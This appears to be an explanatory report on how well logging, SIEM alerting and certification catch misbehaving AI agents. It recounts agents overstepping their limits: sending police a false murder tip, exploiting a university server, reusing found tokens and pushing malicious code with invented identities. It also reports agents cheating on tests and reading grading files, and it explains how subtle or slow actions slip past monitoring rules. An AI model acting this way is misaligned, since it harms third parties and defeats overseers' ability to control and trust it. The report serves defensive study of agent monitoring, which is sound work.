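# Do audit logs and compliance frameworks catch misbehaving AI agents?

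## What it takes to catch a misbehaving agent

On July 18, 2026, an AI agent that Anthropic was testing used a public web form to send the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's test logs contained a record of the run, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports, but nobody at the company noticed the tip until September 28, ten weeks later.

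Companies monitor their AI agents largely with the methods they already used for employees and ordinary software. They log activity, run software that searches the logs for signs of trouble, and pay outside auditors to confirm to customers that they do these things. How much these methods reveal about an agent depends on what the agent did wrong and on what counts as catching it.

### Agents, records and alerts

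An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a command line, a browser or a company's own software, and uses the result to choose the next action. It often takes many steps without a person watching.

An audit log is a time-stamped record of who did what in a system, which the operator keeps for later inspection. A single line might show which account sent a form, when, and to what web address. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including the instructions, the reasoning the model wrote out, and every tool call and result. The transcript of the Philadelphia run would contain the wording of the tip, which an audit log line like the one above would omit.

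A company of any size produces far more log lines than people can read, so many companies use security information and event management (SIEM) software. It gathers logs from many systems and raises an alert when a rule or a model flags some recorded activity. The alert itself does nothing to the agent, and someone still has to review the flagged activity.

"Certification", used loosely, covers documents in which an outside assessor reports on a company's safeguards. One example is SOC 2, which is technically an accountant's report, though customers tend to treat it as a certificate.

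An agent misbehaves when it takes an action that its operator did not authorize or would not have approved, whatever the cause. This definition deliberately leaves out intent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". That may well be right, but the police still received a false witness statement.

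### Three meanings of "catch"

The most demanding meaning is to stop the action before it takes effect. This needs a check that sits between the agent's decision and the tool, and that can refuse. After the police tip and some related cases, Anthropic said it had built tooling that blocked all of them when the company tried it on them, Bot Mutiny reports. (Those were cases the company already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about the next one.)

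Catching an agent can also mean, more weakly, noticing in time to limit the harm. The clearest example comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests new models, which ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorized actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of those runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. This activity began on July 25, 2026. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

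The alert worked, but the agents still had up to three days before AISI caught them. AISI attributes the delay to relying on general network monitoring, which picked up the traffic after the fact, and having nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding monitoring for evaluations that could flag or block an action while it happens.

In the weakest sense, catching a misbehaving agent means working out afterwards what it did. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began searching stored transcripts of hacking tests to see whether its model, Claude, had reached the internet when it should not have, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that one of the three had gone undetected for months. The first search missed a set of transcripts, however, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, according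 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Reconstruction is useful because it lets a company warn the people affected and fix the opening, but it does nothing about harm already done. An operator with complete logs and no one reading them has this third ability and neither of the others. A company's claim that its monitoring "catches" bad behavior can obscure this difference. Some operators are now trying to build more than one of these abilities at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's higher-risk training environments and, separately, an expansion of "offline" monitoring, which reviews activity after it has happened, to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

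### Three kinds of misbehavior

In a technical intrusion, an agent exploits a software flaw, steals credentials or moves from one machine to the next. Security teams have spent decades looking for human attackers who do the same, so they can write rules in advance to detect many of these steps. One of the four categories in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is of this kind. In the example that Bot Mutiny summarizes, a Claude model could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server. It found a script there that returned any file on request, used the script to fetch the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. That sequence is recognizable, but the university, not the agent's operator, holds the server's logs.

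In a different kind of misbehavior, the agent uses permitted actions for a wrong purpose. Badal Bhushan, who designs identity and authorization systems for companies that use agents, distinguishes the two kinds in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026). In a "containment failure," the agent defeats security controls to widen its access, while in an "authority failure," it uses access it already has for something well outside its task. Bhushan classifies AISI's incident as an authority failure because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and no agent broke out of the test environment.

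The distinction is useful, though the AISI case doesn't fit it as neatly as Bhushan suggests. The agent used Tor to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, and the Tor traffic set off the alert. The fake identities and the pressure on the maintainer were surely more alarming, but they triggered no alert. If the agent had managed without Tor, it is hard to say what would have raised the alarm inside the institute, or when.

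Other cases fall between the two. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, read the settings file of a local government's property map, found working access tokens in it and used them to send requests straight to the server behind the map, without breaking through any access controls. A server that checks only whether a token is valid would treat such a request like any other.

The remaining kind of misbehavior occurs in the work itself, when an agent makes false statements or cheats. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases from model evaluations and public documents, mentions more than 100 solutions that its compilers judged to be cheating, and they suspect there were further attempts that failed. TechTarget gives the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which used an unintended internet connection to look up answers on GitHub instead of solving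 the problem. In a hypothetical office case, an agent might report that it has checked 400 invoices when it has checked 30. It would write that sentence to a file in the same way if it were true.

The police tip belongs under two of these headings because its content was false and the action that delivered it, a form submission, was allowed. The agent's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

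Misbehavior is subtle when each single action is technically permitted and resembles ordinary work. Permitted actions taken for a wrong purpose are usually subtle in this sense, as are most false statements, but most intrusions are not. Cheating is subtle in some cases and not in others. Kimi K3's shortcut, for example, ran over a network connection that the testers did not intend, and a rule can be written to flag unexpected traffic. Subtlety describes how the behavior looks in the records and has little to do with how serious it is. Inventing people to deceive a stranger is serious, but it can consist entirely of creating accounts and posting comments.

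### The chain from action to response

An operator can catch misbehavior in the second sense in time to limit the harm only if several steps succeed in sequence.

1. Some system records the action.
2. The record identifies the agent as the one that acted. This can fail in embarrassing ways. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had been revoked already.
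3. A rule or a model flags the activity.
4. A person looks at what the rule or model flagged and judges it correctly. Security staff call the first such decision triage: dismiss the alert, investigate it or stop the activity.
5. Somebody acts on that judgment, soon enough to matter.

In OpenAI's case, the fourth link also failed. A monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, weeks before the breach became public, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

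Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents was that the agents "weren't being monitored". This seems about right for Anthropic's tests, where the models ran without the company's usual monitoring for misuse. It is too simple for OpenAI's case, where a monitoring tool raised an alert but the people who examined it reached the wrong conclusion. More monitoring of the same sort would have given the same people more alerts. Better monitoring might have helped. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails that the company uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe if they had been switched on.

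The links multiply, and the product is lower than people tend to expect. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose that the logs record 0.9 of all misbehavior in a form that identifies the agent (this folds the first two links into one figure). Rules flag 0.5 of what the logs record. People judge 0.6 of the flagged cases correctly, and somebody acts in time on 0.8 of those. The share that the operator catches in time is then

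0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.216,

or about 0.22. No single step looks disastrous, and nearly four cases in five get through.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is conditional on the step before. The 0.6 has to be the share of real cases flagged by the rules that analysts judge correctly, seeing them as they appear on screen. If a company tests its analysts on tidy training cases and gets 0.9, it can't use that figure in the calculation.

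The example also suggests that improving flagging would help more than improving recording. Perfect recording would raise the result from 0.22 to only 0.24, while raising the flagged share from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.39.

But a single average can hide large differences between types of case. Suppose, still with invented figures, that half of 1,000 cases are intrusions and half are subtle. Rules flag 90% of the recorded intrusions but 10% of the recorded subtle cases, and people correctly judge 65% of the flagged intrusions but 15% of the flagged subtle cases. The recording and response rates stay the same as before.

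| Cases left after each step | All | Intrusions | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Recording | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| Flagging | 450 | 405 | 45 |
| Judgment | 270 | 263 | 7 |
| Action in time | 216 | 211 | 5 |

The overall rate is still 0.22, but the operator catches about 42 percent of the intrusions and 1 percent of the subtle cases. An action that looks like ordinary work can avoid matching a rule and also seem harmless to the person who reads the alert, so low rates at the two steps probably occur together. A company that tested its monitoring mostly on intrusions would greatly overestimate how well it works.

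A case that drops out of the chain can still be caught in two ways. A later search through the stored records gives the flagging step another try, but it can catch no more than the first step recorded, 0.9 in the example, and it comes too late to limit the early harm. Someone outside the company may also catch the case. In AISI's incident, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Outsiders are not dependable either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own website's records, marked as spam, and did not know about it until Anthropic told them.

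Certification doesn't supply any of the figures multiplied to get the overall detection rate. An auditor checks whether steps such as logging, alerting and review exist and whether staff carry them out. This has some value, because if a company keeps no logs, the first figure is zero and so is the overall rate. But a team that judges six in ten real cases correctly and a team that judges one in ten correctly may both review their alerts every working day, and an auditor can't tell them apart by confirming that they do.

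## Recording what the agent did

The worked example above used a single figure of 0.9 for both recording an action and linking it to the agent. Whether a real company gets near that figure depends on which records it keeps.

For example, a sales manager asks an agent to read a table of customers and e-mail a summary to a colleague. The agent does so, but includes the customers' private phone numbers, which nobody asked for. This misbehavior is mild, and it is subtle because the agent had permission to query the table and send the e-mail.

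### What each kind of record contains

| Record | What it would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud log | The account that read the table, and when, if the company has switched this logging on | The contents of the rows, the reason for reading them |
| Operating-system log | Programs that ran on the agent's machine, files they opened, addresses they contacted | The text of the query and the e-mail, if both traveled over encrypted connections |
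| Application logs | In the database, the query; in the mail system, the sender, recipient and time | Any link between the query and the e-mail, the manager's instructions |
| Network log | Connections to the database and the mail server, with times and data volumes | The contents, and usually which program on the machine made the connection |
| Agent transcript | The instructions, the query, the rows it returned, the text of the e-mail | What happened inside any script the agent ran, independent proof that the e-mail went out |

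Only the transcript contains both the phone numbers and the instructions, which didn't ask for them. The sender's mailbox would also hold a copy of the e-mail. The other records show only that an account read a table it had access to and that an e-mail went to a colleague.

Some of these records don't exist unless someone turns on logging for them. CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud platform AWS, separates management events, such as creating a database, from data events, which are operations on the data itself. AWS's *Logging data events* says that CloudTrail leaves out data events by default and that they are often high-volume and cost extra. A company that never changed the default could have a record of who created its customer table but not of who read it. AWS's *WKLD.07*, which is guidance for customers, recommends logging data events for sensitive stored files.

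The transcript is more detailed, but it has one entry per action, and a single action can run a script that does many things. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) measured what transcripts leave out. They ran agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to an address) made by each agent and every program it started. In one run, an agent checking a bibliography for invented references executed a short piece of code. The transcript listed this as one action, but the system calls included 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

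That case was harmless, but the researchers also constructed one in which a tampered instruction file leads the agent to run a script that uploads the user's private login keys. The transcript contains one command, which finished without an error, while the system-call record shows that the script opened the key file and connected to an outside address.

The same method revealed behavior that tests of the finished work had missed. Two of the researchers inspected 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. In 16 of them (18 percent), the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in six of those it had read the benchmark's grading files. "Unrelated" is a looser standard than misbehavior, since an unrequested web search counted, but reading the grading files is harder to excuse.

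A fuller record is not enough by itself to reveal misbehavior. Bühler and colleagues also applied fixed rules to the system calls in 25 runs with a planted attack. The agents carried out the attack in 18 runs and the rules flagged 14 of those, a recall of 0.78 (recall is the share of real misbehavior that a monitor flags). The rules raised no false alarms in the 32 runs where no attack took place. All four misses were the same attack, in which a script added an outside destination to a project's settings. The change was made inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, so it broke none of the rules.

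The recording didn't measurably slow the agents down, although with ten runs per condition the comparison could have detected only a large slowdown. A bigger limitation is that system calls don't show why an agent acted. An investigator needs the transcript for that, and even the transcript may not explain it, because some model providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form and the customer can read only a list of actions.

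### Operational, cognitive and contextual records

No single record is enough, so it helps to collect several and link them. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes three kinds. Operational records cover which function the agent's software called, how long the call took and whether it succeeded. Cognitive records hold the exchanges with the model, including any reasoning, plans and reflections the model wrote out. Contextual records cover interactions with other systems, such as database queries, web requests and file access.

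In the customer example, the operational record would show that the agent called its e-mail function and that the call succeeded. The cognitive record might contain a sentence such as "the colleague will probably want to ring these people". The contextual record would have the query, the number of rows returned and the request to the mail service. Every record has a time, the agent's name, a trace ID that all records from one run share, and a span ID that marks a single step. An investigator can use these to trace the e-mail back to the reasoning just before it.

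The scheme works well as a checklist. For instance, a company that has only database and mail logs has contextual records and nothing else. AgentTrace does not test how well such records support an investigation, and some of its design choices would hinder one. It stores summaries of inputs and results, so the phone numbers could be lost. A logging failure never stops the agent, which is sensible for a product but means the agent can keep running while part of the record is missing.

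Small details of a record's format can also affect what a monitor catches. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) used this scheme in a monitor that filters actions before a model examines them. In two harmful runs, the filter missed the crucial browser click because the record gave the page element's number instead of the button's text. They also warn that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning, so cognitive records deserve less trust than the other two kinds.

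### When a record is complete enough

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case much like the one above. An agent reads customer records and sends an e-mail, and the next day the recipient reports that the message disclosed something it shouldn't have. For an audit to be defensible, the paper requires that the auditor be able to establish five things, namely what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

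For what the agent did, they use two measures:

- action coverage = relevant actions that appear in the record ÷ all relevant actions
- record fidelity = the share of the necessary fields that the record preserves, averaged over the actions that appear

Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls, and reconstructing each one requires five fields: the tool, the input, the output, the caller and any approval. A log that includes all ten calls but records only the name of the tool scores 1 on coverage and 0.2 on fidelity. The company could truthfully tell a customer that it logs every action its agents take, even though the log lacks four of the five fields needed to reconstruct each call.

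Context means the stages of the run, including the failed ones. In the researchers' example, a policy check blocks the agent's first e-mail, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log has only the query and the e-mail that was sent, the auditor can't tell whether the agent's first e-mail passed the check or the agent worked around it. Retries, fallbacks and approvals are among the events that agent tools most often fail to record.

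Nian and colleagues allow three answers to whether an agent followed a policy: it did, it didn't, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never captures, the record is always insufficient, however many events it contains. For example, a company can't use its logs to check the rule "exports of customer data need approval" if those logs have no approval field.

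This works only for rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues say their method does not cover rules such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". Someone would likewise have to judge whether the phone numbers belonged in the summary, even if the log met all five requirements.

### Whose action was it?

An agent usually acts with someone's credentials, often a token, which is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission to act for an account. If the agent queries the customer table with the sales manager's token, the log entry may look exactly as it would if the manager had run the query. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes this problem, which is real even though Auth0 recommends its own products to address it.

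If ten agents use the same service account, the log records the same account name for all of them, with no way to tell them apart. A shared credential can also hide which person was behind an action. Teleport, another seller of identity software, describes a setup in which every user's requests run under one AWS role, and CloudTrail records the role but not the person who triggered the action.

The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity. Microsoft offers this through Entra, its login system, and logs the sign-ins of agents that have an Entra identity. Somebody then has to decide what each agent may do, keep those permissions up to date and remove the identity when the agent is no longer used. Even with separate identities, a log entry such as "agent 7 read the table" doesn't show who asked the agent to read it.

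A fuller answer is to record the delegation, so that the log names the user and marks the action as an agent's. Customers told AWS that they wanted agents to work under existing permissions, with the option of stricter rules for AI actions than for direct human ones. AWS now runs servers that connect agents to its services, and it says these servers mark every call that passes through them. This requires little of the customer, but it covers only calls made through those servers. An agent with a command line and a copy of the user's keys could presumably call the same services directly, without the marker.

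Session identifiers tie an action to one run or sign-in. With one common login method, AWS attaches the sign-in session to each call, so an investigator can trace the call back to where it began. Auth0 recommends passing a run ID through every system the agent touches. If even one system drops the ID, investigators can't use it to trace the whole run. For sensitive actions, Auth0 also suggests asking the user to approve on a phone. This leaves a clear record of consent but interrupts people, so it suits exports and payments better than calendar lookups.

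These remedies work less well when agents hand tasks to each other. If agent A delegates to agent B, and B runs a third-party add-on that fetches the data, a typical log records only B. Nian and colleagues found that their own recording tool captured the immediate actor and the session but only part of the chain behind them. They list recording the full chain as an open problem.

### Protecting the log from changes

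A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it, and an agent with a command line may be able to edit any file on its machine. The basic protection is to keep the log in append-only storage somewhere the agent can't reach. Zhang and colleagues use a design in which agents can send entries to a separate logging environment but can't read or change existing ones. In their experiments, they assume that nobody tampers with the log. A company has to check that its own setup justifies this assumption, particularly if its agents have administrator rights.

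A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same string. Each entry's hash covers its own text plus the hash of the entry before. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Input to the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
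| 1 | 10:02, agent 7 reads customer table | Text 1 | 7c1 |
| 2 | 10:04, agent 7 e-mails summary to Ortiz | Text 2 and 7c1 | e04 |
| 3 | 10:05, agent 7 reports task complete | Text 3 and e04 | b92 |

Suppose an intruder changes the recipient in entry 2. Its text now produces a different hash, say 5d8, which doesn't match the stored e04. If the intruder replaces e04 with 5d8, entry 3 stops matching, because b92 depended on e04. The intruder can make the whole chain consistent again by recomputing entry 3, but the chain then ends in a new value, so anyone who kept a copy of b92 elsewhere can tell. Someone with that copy can also tell if an intruder removes entry 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two entries.

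A digital signature gives similar protection if the intruder can't get the signing key. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signed records. An outsider can verify signed records without trusting the company's own systems. Signing protects a log only from the moment it is signed, so signing old logs doesn't show whether someone had already changed them.

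None of this can show whether an event was left out of the log. If the agent's software had never written the entry about the e-mail, the chain would contain only the other two entries, and every hash would match. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the log numbers only the entries it receives. A false entry also gets the same protection as a true one. To find a missing entry, an investigator has to compare the log with a record from another source, such as the mail server's, which is the best reason to keep more than one of the five kinds of record.

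Signed, chained records at least take little time to produce. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a tool that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls.

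Their other measurements are less convincing. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and took the 617 security findings as a sign that the projects would be hard to audit. But security findings are little direct evidence about logging. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, the scanner automatically classed 615 of its 680 raw findings as likely false positives.

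They also tested whether an investigator can tell which agent wrote what when the logs are gone, using faint statistical signals that the agents' models embed in their text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. When all agent names were removed, it assigned only 22 to 24 percent correctly, although the alternatives reached 4 percent at best. The researchers built all three tools themselves, examined no commercial systems, and acknowledge that they never carried out a complete audit of a single running system.

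### Gaps in vendors' logs

Most companies rely on the vendor's product to log what an agent does instead of building their own logging, and the vendor's logs can be wrong. On July 4, 2025, a researcher at the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes returned information from a file without recording the access in the audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the researcher found this by accident while trying to generate log entries to test a product. Someone at another security company had reported the same problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for August 17 and said it had no plans to tell customers.

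Pistachio describes the resulting log as empty, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes its entries as incomplete. If the second account is more accurate, this was a failure of fidelity more than of coverage. Either way, the customer couldn't tell from the log which file Copilot had opened. Microsoft's fix doesn't restore the details missing from older logs.

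The second documented case concerns changes that people make to agents. Microsoft listed certain administrative actions in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as logged by default. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four of these actions left no entry, including changes to an agent's login requirements and to the logging of its conversations. Microsoft had fixed all four by October 2025. In November, logging failed again for two of them in testing, and in March 2026 Microsoft said that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. A customer who tested the logs only in October would have missed the later failures.

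Other gaps are deliberate, and vendors disclose them. In March 2026, Anthropic stated on its help page for Cowork, its agent for office work, that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, the interface through which customers collect records. Anthropic advised customers not to use Cowork for regulated work. It later announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that it had closed this gap, though the new coverage excludes Claude Code, its programming agent, when customers run it on the web or through certain other cloud providers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, the company's Atlas browser, which includes an agent, sends no records to OpenAI's Compliance API or to a customer's SIEM, and OpenAI's SOC 2 report does not cover it. Atlas is nevertheless on by default in the Business plan.

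Log entries that the vendor does write can still fail to reach the customer. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), from the security-training organization SANS, warns that Copilot activity silently disappears from a customer's monitoring if one subscription is missing. Another standard feed carries only about 40 percent of the activity in Microsoft's main audit log by default, and nothing in the data shows that the rest is missing.

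### Privacy, cost and retention

The transcript is the fullest record of the customer task, but keeping it would be a privacy problem. It contains every row that the query returned, so anyone with access to it can read those customers' data, including phone numbers. Vendors tend to respond by recording less. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* points out that Microsoft deliberately designed its main audit log to hold metadata and not the text of Copilot prompts.

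Cowork can stream its activity to a customer's monitoring software, but according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, it sends nothing until an administrator sets a destination. Even then, current versions of the desktop app leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the administrator turns those on too. With these defaults, a company whose agent sent an e-mail would learn that the agent called a tool and whether the call succeeded, but not what the e-mail contained. If the e-mail service was connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to other software, the record would also omit the tool's name.

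These defaults are defensible for privacy, but they remove much of what an investigator needs to recognize subtle misbehavior. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection law, which requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction, restricted access and storing hashes instead of the data, but they don't establish which of these would leave enough information for an audit.

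Storage is probably the smaller worry, at least for transcripts. A hypothetical company whose agents complete 5,000 runs a day, each with a 400-kilobyte transcript, would add 2 gigabytes a day, or 360 gigabytes in 180 days, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Low-level records grow much faster, and Bühler and colleagues left out the most frequent system calls partly to keep their logs manageable. Prices also depend on more than disk space. Microsoft charges by the number of audit records for activity in other companies' AI applications, and customers have to enable this paid logging before it collects anything.

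Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days. Anthropic's audit-log export for business customers also goes back 180 days, and it identifies chats without including their contents. Records kept that long would have lasted through the ten weeks that the Philadelphia tip went unnoticed. But records of the January 2026 incident, which Anthropic found only in August, would have expired by July 30 at the latest.

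## Turning records into alerts with a SIEM

The customer summary with the unrequested phone numbers would leave entries in at least three logs, but nobody would normally read them unless a SIEM raised an alert.

### From log entry to alert

First, machines and cloud services forward their log entries to the SIEM. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organization that forwards logs from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which manage accounts and logins. The SIEM's rules cannot trigger alerts for events that only the other two servers recorded.

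The SIEM then converts the entries to a common format. One system may label the address a connection came from "src_ip" while another labels it "sourceAddress", and a search for one label would miss entries that use the other. The SIEM also needs to convert times to a single time zone. Suppose the database logs a query at 09:02 in universal time and the mail system logs an e-mail at 11:04 in a time zone two hours ahead. The e-mail left two minutes after the query. If the SIEM ignores the time zone, the gap appears to be just over two hours, and a rule that looks for both events within ten minutes won't fire.

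Correlation links entries that share an account, a machine or an address. A rule then tests the linked entries against a condition that somebody wrote in advance, and if they meet it, the SIEM raises an alert. Here is a simple rule in plain words: raise an alert if one machine tries to connect to more than 100 different ports within a minute. (A port is a numbered entry point for network connections. A database usually has one and a mail server another.)

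Suppose an agent can't find a database it needs, so it tries 1,000 ports on a server at 50 per second. The table compares this port sweep with the customer summary.

| Step | Port sweep | Customer summary |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The firewall forwards 1,000 connection attempts | The database, mail and network logs forward a few entries |
| Common format | Each attempt has a source, destination, port and time | The same, plus an account name for the query and the e-mail |
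| Correlation | All the attempts came from one machine in 20 seconds | One account made the query and sent the e-mail two minutes later |
| Rule | 1,000 ports, over the limit of 100 | 2 ports, under the limit |
| Alert | Yes | No |

The sweep passes the limit after about two seconds, but the alert might come minutes later because many SIEMs run their searches on a schedule. (A port sweep also set off an alert at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.) An agent that tried one port per second would finish the same sweep in 17 minutes without exceeding the limit.

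Lowering the limit to one port would flag the customer summary, but it would also flag nearly every computer in the company. A rule against e-mails that contain more than 20 phone numbers would be more sensible. However, the mail log doesn't include the text of e-mails, so the company would need a separate scanner, and the rule would also flag salespeople who have good reasons to send each other phone numbers. This e-mail was wrong because the manager hadn't asked for the phone numbers, which the transcript shows but none of the logs collected by the SIEM do.

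Correlation can still make a large difference for attacks that leave several traces. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports simulations in which detectors that alerted on single signals found many attacks only by also raising hundreds or thousands of false positives a day. Two methods that combined signals found most of the attacks they could detect at all with no more than ten false positives a day. These results are best cases, because the simulator logs everything and normally supplies every identifier needed to link the entries. A real company whose ten agents share one service account would correlate the activity of all ten as if it came from one agent.

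### What rules look for

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues) reports that most detection on laptops and servers still relies on rules that analysts write by hand. One example, from the security product Carbon Black, fires when somebody runs Windows' event-log tool with a command that clears a log. The rule makes exceptions for two pieces of text that appear when administrators clear logs for ordinary reasons. Anyone who reads the rule can tell why it fired, and a company can switch it off if it causes too many false alarms.

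This rule would catch an agent that erased its tracks with that tool, but an agent with a command line usually has other ways to do the same thing, and a rule may cover only some of them. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) illustrates this with scheduled tasks, which make Windows run a program at a set time. An attacker can create one with a typed command, a PowerShell script, a settings file or a direct change to the Windows registry. If a technique has eight known forms and a company's rules detect two, Feffer would report its coverage as 2/8, whereas the usual chart would color the technique green.

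That gap probably matters more for agents than for a criminal group with a favorite tool. When one command fails, an agent tends to try another, so it can end up using one that a rule doesn't cover, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule.

### How much simulated attack activity raises an alert

The largest measurements come from companies with a commercial interest. Picus sells software that simulates attacks on its customers' networks, and it publishes the combined results. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) summarizes the latest results, which cover more than 338 million simulated attacks between January and June 2026. The customers' systems logged 58 percent of the attacks and raised an alert for 14 percent.

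If every attack that raised an alert was also logged, then rules flagged 14 ÷ 58, or about 24 percent, of what the logs recorded. The worked example at the start of the report assumed 0.9 for recording and 0.5 for flagging. With Picus's figures in their place, and the same invented rates for judgment and response, the share caught in time falls from 0.22 to

0.58 × 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.07.

Better logging has not helped much so far. Picus Security's *The State of Threat Exposure Management* (2023), based on 14 million attack simulations, reports that 37 percent of attacks were logged and 16 percent triggered alerts. Over three years, logging rose by 21 percentage points and alerting fell by two. The trend is rough, since the customers and attacks presumably changed in between, but it doesn't suggest that storing more logs gives a company more alerts.

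The 14 percent may also look worse than it is. The 2023 edition defines the alert score as a share of all simulated attacks, but elsewhere describes it as a share of successful ones. If the 2026 figure covers all attacks, it includes the 69 percent that the company's defenses blocked, and any of those blocked without an alert count as failures.

A 2025 study by CardinalOps, which sells software for finding gaps in SIEM rules, examined more than 13,000 distinct rules from hundreds of working SIEMs but ran no attacks. It compared the rules with ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' techniques maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. On average, a company's rules covered 21 percent of the techniques and only four of the ten that attackers used most, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*. Yet BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21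 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports that the logs these companies already collected would have been enough to detect over 90 percent.

CardinalOps also found that 13 percent of existing rules could never fire because of problems such as misconfigured log sources and missing fields. SANS warns that teams write rules for log sources that lack the right fields, and describes a search that was futile even though the data was flowing and the tool was running. Broken rules are easy to overlook. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a failed query often returns no report, which staff can mistake for having nothing to report. In Picus's 2026 data, performance problems accounted for 49 percent of rule failures, up from 24 percent a year earlier, and log collection problems accounted for 41 percent.

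Independent academic research gives a reason to be less alarmed by the missing rules. Virkud and colleagues analyzed the rules that Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic offered in October 2022. Each product's rules covered between 48 and 55 percent of ATT&CK's 191 techniques, or about 25 percent without the rules for low and medium risks. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the products. Some of these take place where the products can't observe them, such as on social media. For others, a rule would raise too many false alarms or require knowledge of the customer's business. Full coverage is therefore a poor target, and a company that reached it on paper would probably have many rules that its staff ignored.

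Laboratory tests give much higher figures. In 2025 MITRE ran staged attacks against products from 11 vendors. Sophos says its product missed none of the steps, and Trend Micro (2025) reports full coverage of the major attack steps "after configuration change". MITRE does not rank the products, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* says many practitioners struggle to interpret the results. These results don't contradict Picus's, because they show what a product can do when its vendor adjusts it for a test, while Picus measured what customers get from products they set up themselves and may not have touched since.

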